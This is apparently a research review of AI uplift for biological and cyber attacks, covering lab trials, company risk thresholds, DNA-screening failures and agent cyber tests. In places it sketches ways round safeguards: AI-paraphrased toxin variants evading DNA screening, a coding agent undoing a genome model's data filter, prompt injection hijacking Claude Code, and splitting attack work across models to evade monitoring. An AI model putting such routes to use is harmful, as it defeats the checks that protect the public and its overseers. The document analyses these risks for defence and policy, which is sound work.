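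Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used it less. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' high test scores and these results. Tests written by experts may overstate how much a model can help a novice, or the participants may not have known how to use the models effectively. If the second explanation is right, AI's effect on novices' performance could grow as people become more used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

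### Why five successes against four settles so little

The researchers had planned for many more successes, so this result does not prove that AI made no difference. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people.

In the control group, 5 novices succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds of success were about 0.07. If AI doubled those odds to 0.14, the success rate would be 12.3%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with a baseline this low had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. If AI tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

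The interval around the main result runs from a ratio of 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the control group's 6.6% success rate, those ratios give rates of 1.6% and 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, with no effect, and with an increase that most people designing safeguards would call material.

Though small, the trial was large enough to rule out a system that turned most of these novices into competent virologists. Its upper limit of about 2.6 is also much more useful to threat modellers than earlier guesses, provided they remember that it describes mid-2025 models.

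Whether a 1.42-fold effect matters depends on the other steps in the route. If 50 people in 1,000 could complete a step unaided, 71 could complete it with AI. Multiplying the effect across a whole sequence would be a mistake. Three steps at 1.42 each would give a factor of 2.9, but the same statistical model estimates the effect on the three core tasks together at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

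Participants in the trial also didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would, so their success rates are a poor guide to a real novice's chances. It's less clear which way these omissions bias the estimate of uplift, because AI might help more with planning and purchasing than with handling cells.

Studies that don't require laboratory work can use larger samples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a trial with 527 teams, whose work 67 experts assessed without knowing which teams had used AI. Overall, uplift was below the study's threshold of concern. It was slightly above the threshold for radiological threats, and biological threats were the least concerning.

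*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, recommends that future studies focus more on how uplift happens than on statistical significance. That is good advice because novices rarely finish. A trial that records where people get stuck can show which assumption in a threat model has weakened, even if it can't measure how much the final risk has changed.

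### Better than experts on a screen

Tests on a computer give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who had AI and up to 13 hours to work outperformed experts on several sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the study's sample as 57 novices and the gain in accuracy as 4.16 times. On one of the best-known tests, which covers practical problems in virology, the leading model working alone had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

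The fourfold gain in the computer tests is compatible with the gain of perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory trial, because the two studied different parts of the route. If lack of knowledge was once the main barrier for novices, the computer tests suggest that this barrier is now much lower, and the laboratory trial suggests that others remain.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similarly uneven performance. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in the institute's December 2025 results, models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA) from start to finish. The institute cautioned that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real work. The plasmid result fits the laboratory trial,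 where the models' errors did the most obvious damage in plasmid assembly.

### The zone of ambiguity

These mixed results help explain why Anthropic placed its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong case that biological risk was either low or high. The company had supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too.

This problem gets worse as new models are released. The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and it was unclear whether the estimate of 1.4 still applied.

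Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before the trial started. These stronger protections are aimed mainly at people with modest resources and expertise who seek chemical or biological weapons, and they include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic acted as a precaution, because it couldn't establish whether its models had crossed the threshold. There was some evidence of uplift by then. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports uplift ratios from a controlled trial of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and classes these figures as descriptive. A 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts had found no significant effect.

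A single company can defend precaution fairly easily, because missing a real threat could be disastrous and the safeguards turned out to be feasible at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost. Precaution is less effective at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors by showing them that a model had crossed a threshold, but it admits that its own uncertainty makes for a weak case.

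Precaution also changes what counts as a reason to revise the threat model. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating any strong new model as dangerous in novices' hands unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. That's a sensible default, but the classification now provides little evidence about whether novices benefit from the model. A developer could keep the safeguards for years without learning whether the original assumption was right.

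### From novices to state programmes

Anthropic first extended its thresholds to a much stronger actor in March 2025, two months before it activated the safeguards against novices. The new threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Such a model might design new weapons, speed up existing work or greatly reduce technical barriers.

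Other companies had also begun to distinguish between actors. Microsoft's "High" level, for example, covered meaningful help to an expert creating a novel threat or to a moderately skilled person creating a known one. But in May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only that it was important to measure help to low-skilled actors.

By April 2026 Anthropic was dividing its chemical and biological thresholds by type of weapon. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. The actor is still part of each definition, but state programmes seeking to make known weapons no longer have a separate threshold.

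Anthropic rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, contains the earlier wording, and the current text is in Anthropic's policy.

| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
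| What the model adds | It can "significantly help" | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Severity | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new text is more precise. It describes a team that could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, but would have had to recruit a world-leading specialist if, for instance, only the best AI models of 2023 were available. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists.

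Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company described the change as a clarification, which understates it. More scenarios are now in scope because the severity requirement is easier to meet, but the requirement for what the model adds is stricter, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its most valuable member.

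The difference mattered two weeks later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Yet it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, because the model was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts.

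It would have been hard to deny that Mythos 5 met the "significantly help" part of the April wording. The rewrite may not have changed the verdict, though, because the April text also required harm far beyond COVID-19, and the June assessment doesn't establish that the model could help anyone reach that level. Anthropic justified the change by the danger rather than the cost of compliance, which counts in its favour. But a company that tightens one part of a threshold two weeks before a model comes close to it should publish a verdict under both versions.

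The practical consequences for customers were probably small. Anthropic released the model publicly as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict frontier biological research, and planned to let vetted researchers use its full capabilities. Those measures resemble what Anthropic's policy requires above the CB-2 threshold.

Theft is a bigger gap. For models above CB-2, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse them. The company conceded that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. It didn't believe such states were prioritising this, and judged the overall risk low, though higher than for any earlier model.

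### What Anthropic's expert exercises found

The most striking result came from an exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them experts in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each team had access to Mythos 5 and had 16 hours to devise a strategy.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might reach CB-2.

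This evidence is still thin. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it, and nobody tested whether the planned strategies would work.

Other exercises were less favourable to the model. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, used it to construct catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had serious gaps under critical review. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did better than three with only the internet. Reviewers found that the model made arithmetic errors, gave inconsistent estimates and tended to carry out flawed plans even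 after detecting the flaws.

In chemistry, users with more expertise got more out of the model, which is directly relevant to the choice of actor. An expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, whereas many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial couldn't.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model in the series, agreed that the model probably didn't cross CB-2. But it objected that the verdict relied heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked third parties to check the biological and chemical findings before release, as it had for some other risks. The criticism is fair, because the choice of experts could decide a judgement this close.

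### Measuring help to an expert

Most methods that researchers developed for novices work badly for experts, and the first problem is the baseline. Without AI, a novice would have roughly the internet, which researchers can give to a control group. An expert would also have years of training, colleagues, specialist software and, by now, ordinary AI tools. The control group becomes artificial if researchers take the AI tools away, but if they allow them, the trial measures only the difference between one model and the next.

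The outcome that trials measure has to change too. Counting successes makes sense for novices because most of them fail. A competent team might succeed without AI, given enough time and money, so a trial that counts only successes could find no uplift even if AI had halved the work. Researchers need to measure time, cost, quality, or how many scarce specialists a team can do without.

However, a large speed-up in planning can shorten a weapons programme only modestly. If Mythos 5 reduced 72.5 working days of planning to two, it made that stage about 36 times as fast. In a hypothetical programme of 500 working days, that would save 70.5 days, or about 14% of the total, assuming everything else took as long as before. The effect can be larger if planning is what holds the programme up, or if faster planning lets a team try several approaches instead of one.

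Experts and state programmes are also harder to study than novices. Researchers can recruit 153 undergraduates in Boston, but the world's leading specialists in a narrow field may number in the hundreds, and state programmes cannot be randomised. One alternative to testing experts who use a model is to compare the model with experts. Mythos 5 was tested on predicting how RNA sequences behave and designing better ones, a task 57 skilled professionals had already done to provide a benchmark. On prediction, it scored above the 90th-percentile human. According to the later review of Mythos 5.1, a test of this kind may understate what a model can do, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times as many resources. Experts can also use purpose-built biological models alongside a general one, which further complicates the comparison.

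Finally, misuse by experts is harder to detect because their legitimate work often looks like the dangerous kind. In September 2026, Anthropic flagged five cases of biological work with potential weapons applications over about nine months of activity, as EconoTimes reported, but it didn't claim that any of the users meant harm. If a state stole a model or ran an open one on its own computers, the developer couldn't monitor its use at all. Developers will also struggle to confirm the most worrying capabilities directly. For example, Anthropic couldn't test whether the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced in its exercises would work.

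### The case for keeping novices first

Developers still have reason to worry about novices. In the laboratory trial, the AI group got further at nearly every step, even with models from mid-2025. The study of computer-based tasks found that non-experts from varied backgrounds could match or exceed experts. If better interfaces, laboratory automation or familiarity with AI removed the remaining practical barriers, the change could quickly affect a very large number of people.

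Risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. In an invented example, 10,000 novices try each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten expert teams try, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each group would cause an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year. If AI raised the novices' chances by 40% and doubled the experts', the experts would become the larger risk, at 0.02 against 0.014. But if AI also led ten times as many novices to try, the novices' total would be 0.14. No trial has measured whether AI changes how many people make an attempt.

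Developers can also do the most to stop novices. A classifier on a public product can limit what a lone user gets from the model, whereas a state may be able to avoid the product altogether. States can also hire experts, so a model that replaces a specialist may be less useful to them than to a small group that cannot recruit one.

However, there is growing evidence that AI currently helps experts more than novices. Anthropic later judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, gave "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. An expert team might also create a novel weapon that existing vaccines and treatments can't counter, so the catastrophes expected from experts and novices may differ in severity.

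Public safeguards should probably still put novices first, because there are many of them and classifiers can reach them easily. New research should instead prioritise experts and novel weapons, for which the main evidence includes an exercise with six teams and no control group. Novices have already been studied in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants.

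## Specialised biological models and changing defences

Most human trials of AI in biology have tested general-purpose language models. Biologists also use biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological molecules. A threat model based on chatbot answers mostly leaves out these tools.

*Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes a harmless example of an AI model designing a new protein. The green fluorescent protein, esmGFP, had a sequence very different from natural ones but still glowed when researchers tested it. Designing a new protein goes beyond explaining how such proteins work, which a chatbot can do.

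| | General language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly text and code | Biological sequences, structures and measurements |
| Output | Explanations, plans, code | A sequence, a predicted structure or a score |
| Usual users | Anyone | Researchers with biological and computing skills |
| Skill needed | Asking in plain language | Choosing the tool, preparing inputs, writing scripts, interpreting results |
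| Developers | Mostly large companies | Often small teams with modest computing power |

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, argues that existing AI rules were a response to language models and therefore rely on measures such as refusals and content filters. These work poorly for biological design tools, because filters look for dangerous requests in ordinary language and a design tool may take in one sequence and return another, with no hint of the user's purpose. Many of the tools are also free to download, so nobody monitors their use. A trial that gave novices a chatbot could find no uplift even while experts were getting better designs from a tool the trial didn't include.

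Limits on computing power miss many of these tools too. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students took four months to build an open-source model that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, a leading system for predicting the structures of biological molecules.

Only some biological tools belong in a threat model. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) focused on tools that generate new designs or predict the effects of a biological change. They excluded tools that only display, label or analyse existing biological material, because these do little to remove the main obstacles to a new weapon.

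### Genomes designed by a model

Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In 2025 King and colleagues used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They then made some of these viruses in a laboratory, and Zakaria writes that the viruses could infect and kill *E. coli*.

Threat modellers can no longer assume that AI only retrieves or rearranges what is known about existing viruses. But the experiment doesn't show that an AI model can design a virus dangerous to people. Bacteriophages don't infect humans, and the researchers had the expertise and equipment to test which designs worked.

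The developers of one leading genome model tried to limit misuse by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Righetti and colleagues tested this safeguard against someone using a coding agent. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly undid it in a weekend, and the agent never refused. The effect was modest, since the model's improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The researchers judged the actual risk low because other public models already performed better. Their result matters more for future models whose developers rely on the same safeguard.

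### Rating 57 tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. They defined eight categories, from protein engineering to experimental automation, and found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts. They scored 57 of the most advanced. The composite score took account of how useful a tool's capabilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

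RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber". The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. The 57 tools came from 24 countries.

Red tools make up 23% of those scored, but this isn't an estimate for biological tools in general, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced ones. The ratings seem best read as a list of what to investigate first, since Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. A Red rating doesn't show that someone could cause harm with the tool.

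Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, so a one-off index could go out of date quickly. RAND's follow-up is a continuously updated platform, the Risk Index Observatory, rather than a second edition. RAND plans to automate much of the search for new tools and give governments early warnings. It will publish summaries but share detailed assessments only with trusted government users.

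### How DNA screening failed and recovered

A biological design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which gives the companies a chance to intervene. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. The comparison depends partly on the assumption that dangerous sequences will resemble ones already in the databases.

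In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to doubt that assumption. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to generate thousands of variants of a known toxin, all on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, because each variant had a different sequence but was intended to keep the same structure. Two large DNA suppliers helped them test existing screening systems, which failed to detect the variants.

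Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested several screening tools in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* and concluded that not all could reliably detect redesigned sequences. Some tools evidently did better than others even before anyone repaired them.

The researchers treated the flaw like a newly discovered software vulnerability. They shared it confidentially with the makers of screening software, who deployed patches before the team published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. The patched tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that were scored by computer as more likely to keep their natural function.

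The remaining 3% does not measure an attacker's chance of success, because a redesigned protein would also have to work, and the team had only computer estimates of whether any would. In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that design tools in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. The flaw was real but, at least with those tools, less dangerous than the original result suggested.

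*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test of four patched tools, using 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Performance still varied considerably, with the four tools scoring from about 0.5 to 0.8 in one demanding test, on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance.

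The test included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so it provides little evidence about sequences that most tools had missed.

Together these studies are an unusually complete example of a revised threat model. The original assumption was that screening would catch a dangerous sequence because it would look like a known one. It is more accurate to say that updated screening catches most redesigned forms of known dangerous proteins, as long as design tools can't make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Wittmann and colleagues believe current tools mostly can't do this. If that changes, existing screening software will stop being effective.

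The obvious replacement for similarity search is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for this approach and points out that current methods also flag harmless sequences only because they come from regulated organisms. Work on predicting function has begun, but none of it is ready for routine use.

### Screening rules can strengthen or lapse

Better screening software helps only with orders that someone checks. Sequence screening was still voluntary when AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* appeared in November 2025, and some companies were selling benchtop equipment that lets laboratories bypass outside suppliers. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes existing measures as uneven across the industry and calls for a standard American system.

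In the United States, the rules have depended heavily on who was president. A 2023 executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May he ordered officials to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues still used the 2024 framework as their benchmark, including a stricter recommendation due to apply from October 2026. Screening tools may therefore keep improving while the obligation to use them remains uncertain.

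*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that the United Kingdom, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation to make screening more systematic. Suppliers can ignore guidance that carries no penalty, which leaves careful suppliers with costs that their competitors avoid. Cheaper screening would reduce this problem. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that could make governments less worried about putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

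If screening kept covering the same share of DNA sales, more DNA would also go unchecked as the market grew. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a forecast that the DNA synthesis market will grow from $5.95 billion in 2026 to $24.06 billion in 2034, which would roughly quadruple the value of unscreened sales.

### Agents that operate specialist tools

The skill needed to use biological design tools has been a defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could weaken it by choosing a suitable tool, preparing its inputs, fixing errors and interpreting the results. An agent could make existing tools accessible to more people without advancing biology.

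Lee and colleagues tested the early steps of this process with seven language models working as agents. The agents answered 61 questions about which tool suited a task, once with a list of 53 options and once without it. Many models scored around 80% on questions about what tools do. Random guessing would score about 2% when only one of the 53 options was correct. All the models did worse when the questions described a realistic project, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

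The agents then tried simple exercises with two of the index's high-priority tools. They could operate both, but most of the agents were unreliable, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working on their own. Surprisingly, giving them more biological information did not reliably help. In these exercises, a user's knowledge of biology seems to have mattered less than the agent's ability to run software.

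Commercial models often refused to help or had their answers blocked, especially when a task involved viral proteins. These refusals and blocks are a meaningful barrier, but they cover only models that their developers control.

Agents have probably improved at this kind of work. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 model had earlier scored 0% on a task involving a protein-structure tool, while a specially trained version of GPT-4o scored 10%. The tasks were too different to measure how quickly agents have improved.

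Another benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), tested computer-based biological work relevant to biosecurity and compared agents with PhD biologists who had coding experience. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that agents consistently matched or beat the experts on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity, and the agents could not automate the whole process.

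None of these studies shows a novice using an agent to produce a dangerous design that works. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the agents' protein designs would work, and made nothing in a laboratory. The larger concern is that an agent could coordinate many tools, from the first idea through to automated experiments. This remains an inference, though the Frontier Model Forum says it may become possible "in the near future".

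*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and at directing robotic equipment, but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and unclear physical results. They would therefore mainly help groups that have automated laboratories, such as well-funded non-state organisations.

Developers would also have to look for misuse in different places. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring an agent's tool use, code and data access, because what the agent is doing may not be clear from any single message. The Forum also warns that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside a biological tool, so protecting the tool alone is unlikely to be enough.

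### Do design tools raise the ceiling of harm?

Biosecurity researchers used to divide AI risks into two fairly distinct kinds. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, while biological tools would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts create something more dangerous than before. Righetti and colleagues argue that agents blur this division because they can make biological tools easier for novices to use and let experts try many more designs.

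In *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is already extending what biologists can do. Protein language models can design and improve proteins, and researchers can connect them to experiments whose results guide the next round of designs. The same process could speed up work on vaccines or on more dangerous viruses. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reached a similar conclusion after an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic. Participants found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. Their reaction is a reason to investigate, but an exercise can't establish what the tools can do.

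Biological design tools still produce many candidates that don't work, and someone has to find the few that do in the laboratory. Sceptics can point to this as a limit, but how much testing is needed depends partly on the tools. Suppose that one design in 100 works and each has an independent chance. A team would need to test 69 designs for an even chance of finding at least one that works. If a better tool raised the success rate to one in ten, seven tests would be enough, though the laboratory work would still be difficult.

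Limited data may be a stronger constraint. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a shortage of data on what biological sequences do as a barrier to better models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with modern hardware. The public database used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Even an excellent coding agent can't supply results from experiments that nobody has done, although it could collect scattered existing results into a usable dataset.

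Restricted access is currently the sceptics' weakest argument, because many of the highest-concern tools are already open source. Developers could still restrict future tools or build checks into them. NTI's *Risky Business* describes an early version of such a check for tools that design proteins to bind to other proteins, including ones important to human health.

The sceptics have better direct evidence so far. The bacteriophage experiment involved no threat to people, and the laboratory test of redesigned proteins found the tools unreliable, though those tools dated from early 2024. If data is the main constraint, one new dataset on dangerous viruses could change the threat model more than a better AI agent would. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to both secure such datasets and require DNA screening.

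## Tests of AI agents with tools in simulated environments

An agent that can run biological software can also attack a computer network, and researchers can test its ability to attack networks much more thoroughly than its biological abilities. They can let the agent attack a simulated network and check whether it reached its goal, but no safe test covers every step leading to biological harm.

### What changes when a model can act

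An agent can carry out each step, interpret the errors and decide what to try next, all of which a chatbot left to its user.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows how much difference tools can make. RAND gave people capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, both novices and technical users found the harder ones very difficult. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Models also improved in the meantime, so tools don't explain the whole change, and a real target, unlike a puzzle, may have no way in. The result still contrasts sharply with the 2025 laboratory trial, where novices had to handle the cells themselves, because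 most of the practical work in cyber security is done in software.

Agents also make attempts easy to repeat. Suppose an agent succeeds three times in ten. If someone runs five copies and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, and a failed attempt can alert the target, so the real figure against a single network would be lower. But an attacker who doesn't care which of a thousand networks they breach can spread the attempts among them.

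*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau. Someone who knows little about security can therefore make up for some of that lack of knowledge by paying for longer runs.

Misuse also becomes harder to spot, as it does with biological tools, because an agent's individual actions often look innocent. Administrators list the machines on a network, read configuration files and log in to servers every day. The harm comes from the order of the actions and the lack of permission. OpenAI therefore monitors everything its Astra model does during a task (the full trajectory), along with the reasoning the model writes out as it works (its chain of thought). During training and evaluation, OpenAI's monitors can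 trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. An attacker could still divide the work between several companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part.

Sometimes an outsider attacks the user by planting instructions in something the agent reads. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* mentions a researcher who hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a page. An attacker using this method needs no account with the developer, so identity checks and bans don't help.

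### Assessing a product with its tools

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry, and the company activated the matching safeguards. This was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, it had concluded that its o3 model did not reach "High" in any category.

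The decision doesn't show how much the tools mattered, because ChatGPT agent also ran on a newly trained model. But it does show that the developer assessed the whole product, including the browser and the ability to run code, rather than relying on its verdict about an earlier model.

Other tests give more direct reasons to revise threat models. Anthropic described an experiment with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general plan into specific commands. Researchers tried six models on ten simulated networks, one modelled on the Equifax data breach and none with active defences. With the toolkit, every model achieved at least partial success on the Equifax network. The Next Web reported that when the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked models by the threat they posed, adding a cheap piece of software was enough to erase the ranking. Safeguards also varied. One model refused a task because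 it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out.

An assessment of a model applies only to the tools, safeguards and computing budget used in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the computing budget changed both what agents could do and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing.

### Time horizons and the end of the scale

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80% reliability succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert about two hours.

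AISI measures this for cyber tasks such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

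METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has a similar series for software engineering, in which the doubling time has been about 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, using a 50% success rate. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Doubling every 89 days means growth of about 17 times in a year, compared with about seven times when doubling every 4.2 months.

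By spring 2026 the best models were also reaching the limits of the tests. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, with each task capped at 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated a time horizon. METR had the same problem. It estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

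These measurements are enough to refute a threat model that assumes agents lose track after an hour, but not to establish whether the latest models can manage a week's work. A developer that planned to revisit its threat model when the horizon reached 40 hours would therefore now need a different measure. The measurements also don't cover every ability that a real attack needs, and agents still fail at some things people do quickly.

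### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

Individual tasks leave out the difficulty of combining skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

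| Reported | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
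| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The result on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, is better evidence of improvement because the April version had never finished it. Both May results came from a later version of the same model, and AISI pointed out that estimates can change without a new release. A company that reviews its threat model only when a developer announces a new model would miss such progress.

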